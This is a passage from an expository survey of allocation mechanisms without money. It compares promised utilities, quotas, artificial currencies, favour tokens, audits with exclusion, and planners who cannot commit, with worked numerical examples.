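These agents all report honestly, even those whose promises are reduced. In Guo and Hörner's mechanism, the agent who needed the good most often in the early rounds loses it forever, and the agent who needed it least often receives it forever, regardless of their later needs.

One defence of the rule is that the agents would have agreed to it at the start. Myerson's insured person prefers the contract that leads to ruin, worth a steady 0.990, to the one with competing bankers, which leads to riches but is worth 0.975. With a discount factor of 0.9, the person cares much more about protection against a bad year now than about wealth in the distant future. The rule also favours nobody in advance, because all agents face the same odds before the first round.

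This defence is strongest when the person who agrees to the rule also bears the consequences. The director of a food bank may claim a lot this year and leave a successor with a small promise. The people who go hungry under the successor did not make the claim or agree to the rule. If the planner gives their needs the same weight as those of people today, the current director's discount factor is the wrong one for judging the outcome.

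The mechanism also assumes that the planner is willing to carry out the ending. Guo and Hörner mention nurses deciding which patients' alarms to answer. If a hospital followed the mechanism exactly, nurses would eventually ignore every call from some patients, however urgent. Guo and Hörner acknowledge that once the promise is zero, the planner and the agent would both gain by starting again.

Myerson suggests that societies may want to restrict the contracts people can sign, and cites Solon's law in ancient Athens, which prohibited citizens from offering themselves as security for loans. In Myerson's example, an inalienable right to deal with other bankers lowers the contract's value to the person by about 1.5% and prevents their eventual ruin.

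A planner without money could protect agents by guaranteeing each a minimum chance of winning, whatever anyone reports. In the running example, the planner could settle one round in five by tossing a coin and use promises in the other four. Each agent would always win at least a tenth of the rounds. Welfare would fall by at most 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.033 per round, or 5% of its first-best level.

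## How do promises compare with quotas, budgets and artificial currencies?

Organisations that allocate without money often give people points to spend or limit how often they may make a strong claim, instead of using promised utilities. These schemes are easier to explain than a promise mechanism, and some protect agents against dishonest rivals, but they are usually not exactly truthful.

### Limiting how often each claim may be made

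Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proposed a quota on reports. If the planner knows how often each utility should occur, it can limit each agent to reporting that utility that often. In the running example with 100 rounds, the planner could give each agent 100 tickets, with numbers evenly spaced from just above 0 to just below 1. Each agent hands in one ticket per round, and the higher number wins.

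An agent has to use every ticket once, so it cannot exaggerate overall and can only choose the order in which it uses them. Since a higher ticket wins more often, the agent does best by using its highest ticket when its utility is highest, and so on down to its lowest.

The tickets do not match the utilities exactly. For example, an agent whose highest utility in 100 rounds is 0.96 still uses its 0.99 ticket in that round. This rarely changes who wins, and when it does, the two agents' utilities are close. If both agents can see all their utilities at the start, I estimate the loss is roughly 0.0016 per round.

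Jackson and Sonnenschein's argument covers any kind of group decision, as long as the planner's target rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would give some agent more on average without giving another less. If an agent could gain by swapping its reports between two kinds of round, the others would still face the same mix of reports, so their average utilities would not change. The planner could then have built the swap into the target rule and made that agent better off without making anyone else worse off, which contradicts the assumption that the rule was efficient.

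One of their examples is a vote between two options. Two voters each favour one option, either mildly (a difference of 1) or strongly (a difference of 2), with all four cases equally likely. In a quarter of votes the two disagree and one cares more, but asking how much they care is useless because both would say "strongly". If the planner links two such votes and lets each voter claim a strong preference in only one, each has a reason to claim it in the vote that matters more to them.

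A quota also protects an agent against the others. Whatever a rival does, the rival's 100 tickets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an agent that uses a ticket of 0.7 wins about 70% of the time. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, over many rounds, an agent that is as truthful as the quota permits gets close to its target utility however the others behave. Every equilibrium therefore comes close to the target, and the gains from forming a coalition vanish. For larger groups, they adjust the mechanism to prevent collusion.

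*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the claim that agents are as truthful as the quota permits. In its example, an agent wants option A in two rounds and option B in a third, but must report A, B and C once each. One lie would be enough, since the agent could claim C in one of the first two rounds. But if C would be disastrous in those rounds, the agent prefers to claim B in one of them and C in the third, which takes two lies. With m possible utility functions, an agent may tell up to m − 1 times as many lies as the quota requires. The share of lies still goes to zero as rounds are added, so the theorem still holds.

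### What quotas cost when agents discount the future

Jackson and Sonnenschein assume a fixed number of equally important rounds and agents who know all their utilities at the start. Balseiro and colleagues adapt the quota to endless rounds with discounting, where agents learn their utilities one round at a time. They divide time into cycles and give each agent a new quota in each cycle.

Both short and long cycles cause problems for a quota. Suppose an agent's utility is high or low with equal probability, so it must report "high" in exactly half the rounds. In a short cycle, the share of rounds with high utility is often far from half, so the agent must often lie. In a long cycle, discounting makes the early rounds worth much more than the late ones, and a rival can use up its "high" reports early, when they do the most harm.

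| Rounds per cycle | Share of reports that must be lies | Weight of the cycle's first half (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 4% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 99% |

Balseiro and colleagues prove that an agent can protect itself fully in the limit only if cycles grow longer as γ approaches 1 but remain much shorter than 1/(1 − γ) rounds. A cycle of τ rounds forces an agent to lie in about √τ of them. The agent does best to leave these lies until the end of the cycle, but the cycle is so short that discounting barely reduces the loss from them. The loss per round is therefore of order √τ/τ = 1/√τ. Since τ has to stay below 1/(1 − γ), this loss is at least of order √(1 − γ).

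With smooth utilities, promises lose only order 1 − γ. This isn't directly comparable with the √(1 − γ) bound for quotas, which assumes that agents have only two possible utilities. If two agents share the same two utilities, they often tie, and promises then lose far less than 1 − γ, so quotas look even worse. If the two agents' utilities never tie, the frontier has a corner and promises also lose order √(1 − γ), so quotas have no worse a rate. For smooth utilities, the ticket example suggests that fine-grained quotas may lose much less than √(1 − γ), since most forced lies are then small.

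### Paying with credits

A quota limits each report separately. An artificial currency replaces these limits with a single budget of credits that agents can spend as they like. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) shows how to convert any one-round mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses credits. As the number of rounds grows, both the gain from lying and the loss in performance approach zero. An earlier paper, *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings*, does this with a repeated all-pay auction, in which agents give up the credits they bid whether or not they win. The planner sets each agent's endowment of credits and a fixed price list.

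In the running example, the planner can charge v²/2 credits for a report of v, which is the expected payment in a second-price auction. An honest agent then spends 1/6 of a credit per round on average. Over 100 rounds, the total averages about 16.7 credits, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the planner hands out exactly 16.7, an honest agent runs short about half the time. With 3 extra credits, the chance falls to about 2%.

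The extra credits give agents a reason to exaggerate, because credits are worthless after the last round. An agent that expects to have 3 left over can use them to report 1 instead of 0.5 eight times. More generally, for honest agents to almost never run out over T rounds, the planner must give each one extra credits of order √(T log T). By exaggerating, each agent can then gain up to order √(log T/T) per round on average.

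Blanchard and Jaillet report that, when utilities take finitely many values, the 2021 artificial-currency mechanism achieves welfare within order 1/T of the first-best, but truth-telling is a best reply only up to an error of about √(log T/T). Exactly truthful mechanisms generally lose order 1/√T with such utilities, so the currency seems to do better on welfare.

But its 1/T figure assumes that agents report honestly even though they could gain a little by lying. The tolerated gain is √(log T/T), ignoring constants, which is 0.21 at T = 100. In the running example, if the highest report won and nobody paid, an agent with an honest rival would raise its average utility from 1/3 to 1/2 by always reporting 1. That gain of 0.17 would count as negligible under a tolerance of 0.21, even though the rule gives agents no reason to be honest. At T = 10,000 the tolerance is 0.03, which is a more meaningful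 limit.

Blanchard and Jaillet conclude that a planner can trade one error for the other, accepting either some welfare loss or some incentive to lie. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* (2025) describes currencies as approximately truthful, and promises as exactly truthful and typically faster to converge. Which yields more welfare in practice depends on whether agents look for small gains from lying, which the convergence rates don't measure. For two agents, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer avoid this question with a currency mechanism whose equilibria all approach the best possible welfare.

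### Promises as a currency with a moving exchange rate

Promised utility is a kind of currency. In the running example, a report of v lowers an agent's promises by an amount worth v²/2 in this round's utility, the same as the charge in the credit scheme. Computer scientists have long studied scrip systems, in which participants trade a resource for tokens at a fixed price. Balseiro and colleagues point out that promises work like scrip, except that the exchange rate depends on everyone's current balance.

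Because the frontier is curved, an agent gains less from each unit the other gives up as its own promise grows. Equal promises trade one for one, but if agent 1's promise is 0.167 and agent 2's is 0.458, each unit agent 1 gives up adds only half a unit to agent 2's promise.

The amount an agent gives up for a given chance of winning also changes with the promises. When agents 1 and 2 have promises of 0.167 and 0.458, agent 1 wins only if its report is more than twice agent 2's. Either agent gives up 0.25, measured in this round's utility, by reporting 1, but agent 2 then wins for certain while agent 1 wins with probability one half. Under a fixed price list, both agents would get the same chance for the same number of credits.

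Credits also put risk on the agent that a promise puts on the planner. The value of 5 credits depends on how the others bid, and the agent has to plan its spending to avoid running out or ending up with worthless credits. With a promise of 0.3, the planner has to work out how to deliver that amount of utility. But the agent has to trust the planner's calculation, which it may not be able to check.

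### Counting favours

Colleagues who cover for each other often keep a rough count of favours without a planner. In a model that Markus Möbius introduced, each of two players occasionally gets a chance to do the other a favour that benefits the recipient more than it burdens the giver. Only the player who gets the chance knows about it. The simplest way to keep the players honest is for the recipient to hand the giver a token with each favour, and for a player who has run out of tokens to receive no favours.

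Artificial currencies can leave worthwhile favours undone, as a small example shows. In each round, one of two players, picked at random, can do the other a favour, giving up 1 unit of utility to provide 3. If γ is 0.9, the players can have at most three tokens in circulation. With four, a player who already held three would not do a favour to earn the fourth, because they would expect to spend it so late that its discounted value would be less than the 1 unit they gave up. With three tokens, every possible split is equally likely in the long run, so a quarter of the time the recipient has no token and the favour isn't done. If γ is 0.99, the players can use 11 tokens and lose only one favour in twelve.

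Players do better with a more flexible count. Hauser and Hopenhayn, in *Trading Favors*, let the rate of exchange between current and later favours depend on how many favours each player is owed, and let these claims grow or shrink over time. In the version that Hopenhayn and Hauser (2004) presented, this rate varies systematically with the history in the best equilibrium. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, find that players gain if the favour owed gets smaller after periods in which nothing happens. This makes sense in the token example, where a player without tokens can only wait for a chance to earn one.

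Tokens can also move between agents who share a resource. Combe, Nora and Tercieux (2025), in *Dynamic assignment without money*, describe the 2009 mechanism of Guo, Conitzer and Reeves this way. An agent who badly wants the resource gives tokens to the other agent for a better chance of winning it, and the other agent spends them later. The mechanism guarantees 75% of first-best welfare however patient the agents are, whereas the welfare loss under promises goes to zero as agents become more patient.

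### Guarantees that hold whatever the others do

In a promise mechanism, truthful reporting is a best reply when rivals are honest. An agent may also want to know what it can secure if its rivals make mistakes, collude or try to harm it. Recent work on artificial currencies addresses this with guarantees for individual agents rather than for total welfare.

The usual benchmark is an agent's ideal utility, the most it could get if it won only its fair share of rounds and could choose which ones. With two equal agents and uniform utilities, each would choose the rounds in which its utility is above 1/2. Its ideal utility is 0.375 per round, more than the 1/3 it gets from the first-best allocation, because both agents sometimes want the same round.

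Such clashes limit what any planner can guarantee. Suppose each of ten agents independently has a utility of 1 in a tenth of all rounds and 0 otherwise. Ideally, each would get an average utility of 0.1 per round, but in 35% of rounds nobody needs the resource, so the planner can deliver only 65% of the ideal. As the number of agents grows, this share falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

*The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, by Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, showed that an agent bidding credits can secure half its ideal utility without knowing anything about the other agents. Later work raised this to 0.59 by letting agents randomise their bids in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. It also showed that no bidding strategy that stays the same throughout can secure more than 0.6 in that auction.

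Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, got past 0.6 by not letting agents choose their bids. Each agent starts with credits equal to its fair share of the rounds, so one of ten equal agents gets 100 credits for 1,000 rounds. In each round, agents choose whether to request the resource, and the planner picks a winner at random from those who request it. If k agents request it, the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k + 1) credits. That is 1.33 credits with one requester, 1.78 with two and 2.42 with ten.

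An agent whose fair share is one tenth makes a request whenever its utility is in its own top tenth. Higher prices help the agent while it has credits left, because they drain its rivals' credits faster, but they also drain its own. At a price factor of 8/3, the agent secures at least 5/8 of its ideal utility whether or not it runs out of credits. Lin and colleagues' computations suggest that no other price list of this form does better.

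This strategy is safe, but it is not an equilibrium, because if everyone follows it, agents have credits left over and would gain by making more requests. Raising all prices by about 2% fixes this for agents with equal shares. Each agent then gets at least 63% of its ideal utility in equilibrium, and can still secure 61% however the others behave.

### The first-price auction again

*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) returned to the ordinary first-price auction with credits and proved a stronger guarantee. The limit of 0.6 does not apply, because Csóka's bidder adjusts its bids to its remaining share of the credits and the number of rounds left. Because the winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, a coalition of rivals can do no more harm than one rival holding all their credits.

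Csóka calls this guarantee the fair floor. For one of n agents with equal budgets, it is 1/n of the expected maximum of n independent draws from that agent's own distribution. This is what the agent would get from the first-best allocation if all the others had the same distribution.

The table compares the guarantees per round in the limit of many rounds.

| | Two agents, uniform utilities | Ten agents, utility 1 in a tenth of rounds |
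|---|---|---|
| Ideal utility | 0.375 | 0.100 |
| Equal lottery, reports ignored | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| 5/8 of ideal utility | 0.234 | 0.063 |
| Fair floor | 0.333 | 0.065 |
| First-best allocation | 0.333 | 0.065 |

With uniform utilities, 5/8 of the ideal is less than a coin toss would give. The 5/8 is a worst case over all distributions, and it is most useful when agents need the resource rarely but badly. The fair floor equals the first-best share in both columns because the agents within each column are alike.

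When agents differ, some allocation may give every agent more than its fair floor. No allocation, even by a planner who sees every utility, can give all agents more than 1.283 times their floors at once. The bound also applies to every equilibrium of the auction as the number of rounds grows. It does not add up utilities, so it makes sense even if the agents' utilities are in units that cannot be compared. The figure of 1.283 is a worst case, and the gap can be much smaller. If the two agents in the running example have a quarter and three quarters of the credits, their floors are 0.200 and 0.429, and no allocation could raise both by more than about 2%.

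To get this protection, an agent has to know its own distribution and follow a randomised bidding strategy that changes with its budget and the time left, whereas in a promise mechanism it only has to report its utility. For bounded utilities, the shortfall from the floor is at most of order 1/√T per round.

### When requests can wait

These results assume that an agent's need disappears if the planner does not meet it immediately. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a computing cluster shared by several laboratories, where a job that does not run today can run tomorrow unless it expires. In each period the cluster runs one job, and every waiting job has the same chance of expiring.

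Each of n laboratories reports how many of its waiting jobs are valuable, meaning in the top 1/n of its own distribution. The planner picks at random among the laboratories that report at least one. For every pair, it also tracks how much one laboratory's reports have reduced the service the other can expect. If that reduction reaches a limit, the laboratory that caused it must report zero for a while. On average, honest reports raise the other's expected service as much as they lower it, so an honest laboratory rarely reaches the limit.

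The guarantee is the largest share of ideal utility that a planner with full information could promise every laboratory, whatever their distributions. If jobs expire immediately, this share is 63% for large groups. It approaches 100% as jobs last longer, because two laboratories that need the cluster on the same day can both use it, one after the other.

The guarantee is informative only over many periods, because it subtracts a total loss of order √(nT), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 10 laboratories and T = 1,000 periods, the loss is about 100, which is the entire ideal utility of an agent whose utility is 1 in a tenth of periods. Over a million periods, the loss is about 3% of that agent's ideal utility.

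### When separate prices for each round are enough

A planner could link rounds even more tightly than a budget does by setting a price for each whole sequence of allocations. Combe and colleagues identify conditions under which this adds nothing. In their model there are finitely many dates, and every agent receives one object at each date, such as a course each semester. There are so many agents that no single one affects demand, and every possible ranking of the sequences occurs among them. Preferences can be linked across dates, so a student's favourite course this semester can depend on the one they took last semester.

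Under these conditions, the truthful and efficient rules are exactly the spot mechanisms, in which the planner sets a price for each object at each date and gives each agent one random budget to spend across all dates. Efficiency here means that no trade of chances at different objects could make some agents better off without making others worse off. This does not guarantee first-best welfare, because the planner learns only how agents rank the sequences. If the planner can also learn how strongly agents feel, a similar result holds when agents first choose among several budget lotteries.

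The result does not show that a planner can treat each round in isolation. Combe and colleagues give an example with two semesters in which a finance course costs 1/3 of the maximum budget in the first semester and 2/3 in the second, while mathematics is free. Each student gets a separate random budget for each semester. Student A most wants to take mathematics and then finance, student B most wants the reverse order, and each student's second choice is the other's favourite.

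With separate budgets, A gets B's favourite order 4/9 of the time, and B gets A's favourite 1/9 of the time. They could swap a 1/9 chance and both be better off, without changing the number of places in any course. With one budget for both semesters, B never gets A's favourite order, so they have no such swap to make.

Real schemes differ on whether participants can save points. Until recently, Columbia Business School let students carry unspent points from one semester to the next. The Wharton School does not, and the usual defence of its rule is that saving points makes students' decisions more complicated. In France, teachers keep one budget of points for their whole career and can earn more by working at schools that few others want.

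Prices for whole sequences can matter again if agents' preferences do not cover every possible ranking, and Combe and colleagues give an example. Even when date-by-date prices suffice, the budget has to carry over from one date to the next. A planner who repeatedly allocates a single resource can treat rounds as entirely separate without loss only in the cases of dominance or strict ranking described earlier.

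## What if the planner does not know the utility distributions, or cannot commit?

So far we have assumed that the planner knows how each agent's utility is distributed and keeps to its rule for as long as the rounds continue, but a charity's headquarters may not be able to do either.

### What the planner has to know

To compute a promise, the planner needs:

- the discount factor γ, which converts a penalty measured in this round's utility into a change in the promise;
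- the distributions of the agent's rivals, which give its chance of winning with each report and so the penalty for that report;
- the agent's own distribution, which gives the average penalty and the average utility the agent receives, so that the planner can keep its promise exactly;
- enough of the frontier to tell which promises it can deliver.

A second-price auction needs none of this, because the winner pays whatever the rival actually reported.

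If the planner is wrong about the distribution of a rival's utility, an agent no longer has an incentive to report truthfully. Suppose the planner in the running example believes that both utilities are uniform, but agent 2's is the larger of two uniform draws. The planner still lowers agent 1's promise by the equivalent of v²/2 when it reports v. But that report now wins with probability v² instead of v, so if agent 1 has utility u, it gains v²(u − 1/2) from the report. Agent 1 therefore does best to report 1 whenever its utility is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

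### Why old reports are an unsafe source

Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) warn in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* that past reports, the obvious source for estimating the utility distributions, are unreliable if the earlier rule gave agents reasons to lie. For example, if the highest report used to win for free, every agent may have reported a utility of 1 in every round.

Reports made under a truthful rule are also unreliable if agents expect the planner to learn from them. Suppose the planner owes an agent an expected utility of 0.1 per round and delivers it by lottery. If the planner believes that the agent's utility averages 0.5, the agent wins 20% of rounds. If the agent spent the previous year claiming an average of 0.25 and the planner believes it, the agent wins 40%, so it has a reason to underreport.

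Agents can also exploit luck. Dai and colleagues consider an estimate that would be badly wrong with probability 1/T after T rounds if everyone were honest. An agent can report honestly for half of the learning period, then start lying only if chance has already pushed the estimate in its favour. This can raise the risk of a bad estimate from 1/T to about 1/√T, or from 0.01% to 1% over 10,000 rounds.

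### A rough guarantee needs only one vector

For the general guarantee of order √(1 − γ), Blanchard and Jaillet need much less than the whole frontier. Their ball lies in the rectangle between zero and the first-best point, where the planner only has to withhold the resource some of the time. To give each agent in the running example 0.3 instead of 1/3, the planner picks the agent with the highest report, without using weights, and hands over the resource 90% of the time.

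To place the ball, the planner therefore needs to know only one point, each agent's average utility under the first-best allocation. A point slightly inside the frontier also works. If its welfare is below first-best by at most order √(1 − γ), the total loss is still of that order. An estimate that is too high is worse, because the ball may then contain promises the planner cannot keep.

The planner still needs the distributions to set the penalties. Without them, it needs some other way to discourage lies.

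### When all the agents are alike

If every agent draws its utility from the same unknown distribution, the planner can check the agents' reports against one another. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) studies a planner that must give each agent a fixed share of T items. In each round, the planner compares the distribution of each agent's reports so far with that of everyone else's. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it stops allocating items altogether. It updates its allocation rule at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, using all the reports received.

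A fixed share alone would not keep agents honest. Yin and colleagues use the same example of two agents with uniform utilities, each entitled to half the items. An agent that reports 1 when its utility is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise, gets every item in the top half of its range. Its average utility rises from 1/3 to 3/8, while total welfare falls from 2/3 to 5/8. The comparison detects this misreporting, because half the agent's reports are 0 and half are 1. An agent that reports 1 − u passes the comparison but wins the items it values least.

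With probability 1 − δ, an agent facing honest rivals can gain at most order √(nT log(nT/δ)) over all T rounds by lying. If everyone is honest, each agent's shortfall from its first-best utility has the same order. Both amounts become negligible per round as T grows, but the mechanism is only approximately truthful.

The proof's threshold is also very lenient. With δ at 1%, it would take about 92,000 rounds to catch the agent that reports only 0 and 1. No pattern of reports can trigger the threshold in the first 21,000 rounds. In practice, a planner would need a much tighter threshold, and would then risk stopping the allocation because an honest agent had unusual luck.

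Stopping for everyone is a severe response, since an agent that wanted to harm the others could end the scheme by sending strange reports. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that people often act in bad faith in real applications. They also note that the comparison fails when agents differ. For example, a food bank with a potato warehouse would appear to be lying when compared with a food bank without one.

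### Checking the winner afterwards

For agents who differ, Dai and colleagues let the planner pay for an audit after allocating the resource, which reveals the winner's true utility. For example, a charity could send someone to see how much of a truckload a food bank used. The planner can no longer take the resource back and cannot impose fines, so its only penalty is to exclude the agent from all later rounds.

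There are T rounds without discounting. The agents know one another's distributions, but the planner knows none of them.

In the simplest version, the planner gives the resource to the highest report, checks the winner with a fixed probability p, and permanently excludes anyone it catches lying. By lying, an agent gains at most 1 in the current round but loses all its future utility with probability p, so an agent that expects more than 1/p from later rounds stays honest. With n agents, total regret over T rounds is at most n(n − 1)/p, and the planner makes pT checks on average.

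| Chance of a check (two agents, 10,000 rounds) | Total regret at most | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | 20 | 1,000 |

A fixed probability of checking is wasteful early on, when agents have a lot to lose, and too low near the end. Dai and colleagues therefore make the probability inversely proportional to the utility an agent can still expect, which is the number of rounds left times the agent's average first-best utility. Blanchard and Jaillet's rough guarantee requires the same vector of averages.

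If two agents have utilities uniform between 0.2 and 1, each averages 0.367 per round under the first-best allocation. With 3,000 rounds left, the planner checks about one winner in 1,100. With 30 left, it checks one in 11, and in the last three rounds it checks every winner. In total, it makes about 26 checks over 10,000 rounds and 38 over a million rounds.

### Asking the agents to correct the estimates

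The planner does not know the averages, and agents would distort any estimate based on the utilities they report. Dai and colleagues instead estimate how often each agent wins, which depends only on who received the resource. To get a lower bound on average utility from this frequency, they assume that at least one agent always has a utility of at least c, a positive number that everyone knows. An honest winner's utility is then at least c, so an agent that should win a fraction q of rounds has an average first-best utility of at least cq.

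The mechanism works like this:

1. The highest report wins if it is at least c.
2. While the planner has no estimate for an agent, it checks that agent every time it wins, and then computes the share of rounds the agent has won since counting began.
3. It asks all the agents whether this estimate is badly wrong. If anyone objects, it goes on counting.
4. If nobody objects, it uses the estimate, q̂, to set the chance of a check from then on. The chance is 4(1 + n²)/(q̂c × the number of rounds left), or 1 if that is smaller.
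5. If a check shows that a winner overstated its utility, the planner excludes it for good and discards all the estimates, because the remaining agents will now win more often.

If the estimate for an agent is too high, the planner checks that agent too rarely. The agent can then lie safely and take resources from its rivals, which gives them a reason to object. If the estimate is too low, the planner checks the agent more often than necessary, and Dai and colleagues expect the agent itself to object. Its motive is weak when checks are perfect, since an honest agent loses nothing by being checked. In the equilibrium they construct, a rival objects when the estimate is more than four times the true figure, and the agent objects when the estimate is less than a quarter of the true figure.

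### How much this achieves

Dai and colleagues prove that this equilibrium has a total regret of at most n², however many rounds there are. The expected number of checks is of order (n³ log T)/c. For the two agents above, total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 4, compared with first-best welfare of about 7,333. The bound is still 4 over a million rounds.

The saving in checks is proportionally smaller in short interactions, because nearly all of it comes from the logarithm in the formula from step 4. With that formula, the planner checks these two agents about 980 times in 10,000 rounds and 1,900 times in a million, in addition to the checks it makes while it is still counting.

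Even when the planner knows the distributions, promises alone do worse in some cases. When the frontier has a corner, their total loss over T rounds is of order √T, or 100 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Checks remove this growth because an honest agent with a high utility keeps its standing, whereas a promise mechanism has to lower its standing after a high report.

For some distributions, any mechanism of this kind has total regret of at least order n, which leaves a gap between n and n². Some checking is also necessary. Dai and colleagues give a two-agent case in which total regret grows at least as fast as √(T/log T) for any such mechanism whose expected number of checks stays below a certain constant. Both lower bounds hold even if the planner knows the distributions. They arise because the winner has already enjoyed the resource by the time of the check, which makes the punishment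 weak.

The main result shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it does not guarantee that agents will reach it. For instance, agents could also object to accurate estimates, which would not hurt them but would make the planner run more checks. The fixed-probability version has much higher regret, but its bound holds in every equilibrium.

### Why the planner cannot simply look for a truthful rule

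The revelation principle lets the planner convert a rule into a truthful one, but the planner must first work out what each agent would claim under the original rule. These claims depend on the other agents' utility distributions, so a planner who does not know those distributions cannot do the conversion.

The planner also cannot find one efficient rule that is truthful for every possible distribution. Dai and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, which implies that such a rule must make honesty the best choice whatever the other agents report. Suppose one agent's utility is always 1/3 and the other's is always 2/3, but the planner does not know which is which. In a single round, an efficient rule gives the agent with utility 1/3 nothing. If that agent also claims 2/3, the planner cannot tell the two apart, and a coin toss would give the liar an expected utility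 of 1/6.

Dai and colleagues therefore accept some lying and look for an equilibrium in which it does little damage. They start with a simpler game. In it, agents may overstate their utilities only when too few rounds remain for the threat of exclusion to deter them, and a winner who does overstate is certain to be excluded. Their reports can depend only on their current utility, the round number and which agents remain.

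In this game, an honest agent loses a resource it should have won only when a liar outbids it. Each liar can do this once, so an honest agent loses at most n resources this way. Its equilibrium utility therefore lies between V − n and V + n(n − 1), where V is its first-best utility over the remaining rounds.

The last step is to show that agents in the real game would not want to break the imaginary game's restrictions. An agent that lies gains at most 1 today and keeps its future with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of a check. Honesty is at least as good if

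1 + (1 − p)(V + n(n − 1)) ≤ V − n,

which holds whenever p is at least (1 + n²)/V. This explains the factor 1 + n² in the chance of a check.

Agents may understate their utilities in this equilibrium. If a rival is about to win by lying, an agent with a higher utility can underreport so that the planner excludes the rival. The agent gives up at least c each time, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 2n³/c.

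The guarantees still hold if agents can inflate the result of a check by up to some fixed amount, because they all inflate their reports by that amount and the ranking stays the same. Random errors are more harmful because they can exclude honest agents. If each check goes wrong with probability ε, truthfulness becomes approximate, and both the gain from deviating and the total regret can reach order εT log T for a fixed number of agents. With 10,000 rounds and an error rate of 1%, this is roughly the √T loss that checks would otherwise avoid, ignoring the log factor.

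### When the planner may break its promises

Exclusion also hurts the planner, because shutting out one of the two agents above lowers welfare from 0.733 to 0.6 per round for the rest of the interaction. The planner would rather forgive the agent, and the threat of exclusion doesn't deter agents who expect forgiveness.

Promises raise the same problem. If the planner in the running example forgot its promises after every round, it would face the one-round problem again, and welfare would be 1/2. The prospect of this loss may be enough to make the planner keep its promises. When promises have moved 0.03 away from the first-best point, keeping them lowers welfare by 0.00135 per round, while losing the agents' trust would lower it by about 0.167.

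That reasoning fails once the promises to the agents total less than 1/2, because the planner could then do better by breaking them and allocating by coin toss forever. In the first simulation of Balseiro and colleagues, the total promise starts at 0.533 and falls below 1/2 after about 72 rounds. The planner would therefore abandon the mechanism long before the lottery phase, which began after 409 rounds on average, and agents would anticipate this.

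In *Repeated Delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) analyze a principal (the planner's role) who cannot commit. In each period of the published version (2020), the principal either freezes investment, so that both sides get nothing, or lets an agent decide whether to adopt a project. Only the agent can assess the projects, and it would like to adopt them all. As in Guo and Hörner's model, the principal rewards restraint today by tolerating bad projects later.

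Guo and Hörner's example shows why such rewards must be limited. Supplying the good in every round loses the planner 0.25 per round. A planner who can commit may end up doing this forever, but one who cannot would stop, since stopping gives a payoff of zero. At best, a planner who cannot commit can promise some rounds of unconditional supply followed by efficient supply, which is worth at most 0.375 per round. With γ at 0.9, this planner would rather quit than supply more than eight rounds unconditionally.

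A planner who cannot commit can still credibly threaten to cut the agent off forever, though it cannot credibly promise to reward the agent forever. If the agent is expected to claim the good every time, the planner does best by supplying nothing, so it would carry out the threat without having committed to it.

When the principal cannot commit, as in Lipnowski and Ramos's model, the agent inevitably loses autonomy, whereas Guo and Hörner's agent ends up with everything or nothing. The best equilibria in Lipnowski and Ramos's model take the form of a "Dynamic Capital Budget" with two regimes, and as the organisation matures it earns less revenue at a higher yield. Guo and Hörner describe the long-run outcome of that model as the principal eventually terminating the agent.

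If utilities persisted over time and the planner could not commit, agents would also hesitate to reveal a utility that the planner could use against them later, and the usual form of the revelation principle would fail again.

### When too much of the resource is a burden

A planner who meets each agent only once has no future allocations to promise or withhold. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani show that the planner can still obtain honest reports if receiving too much is a burden, as it can be for a clinic that has nowhere to store surplus supplies. In their model, the planner visits agents in turn with a limited, divisible stock. An agent gains one unit of utility for each unit it receives up to its private demand, and loses α for each unit above that demand.

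Every truthful rule in this model is equivalent to choosing a set of amounts and giving each agent the one it prefers. This depends on α but not on how demands are distributed. A planner who is wrong about the distributions may offer a poor set of amounts, but the agents will still report honestly.

The simplest rule is a cap, under which agents receive what they ask for up to a limit. Exaggerating gives an agent an unwanted surplus or, if its demand is already above the cap, nothing extra. Salamat and colleagues prove that a cap is optimal for the first of two agents when α is small enough. When agents strongly dislike surpluses, a gap in the amounts on offer can work better. In one example with α = 10, the planner offers anything up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176. An agent with a demand of 0.15 takes 0.071 to avoid the surplus, which leaves more for the next agent. This raises the planner's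 objective, roughly the expected share of demand met for the worst-served agent, from 0.35 to 0.37.

Simulations with three agents in 1,440 settings also measured the loss from ignoring incentives. They applied the best rule for honest agents to agents who exaggerate whenever it benefits them. The loss averaged 36.4% when the stock was 40% of expected demand, and 34.0% when it was 60%. It was smaller when the stock was very scarce, because the rule then limits even high claims, and when the stock was plentiful, because everyone gets enough anyway.

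The best truthful rule recovered part of this loss. With a low surplus cost (α = 0.1), its average advantage over the naive rule fell from 12.0% when demands varied little to 7.9% when they varied a lot. With highly variable demands, raising α to 5 increased the advantage only to 8.5%.
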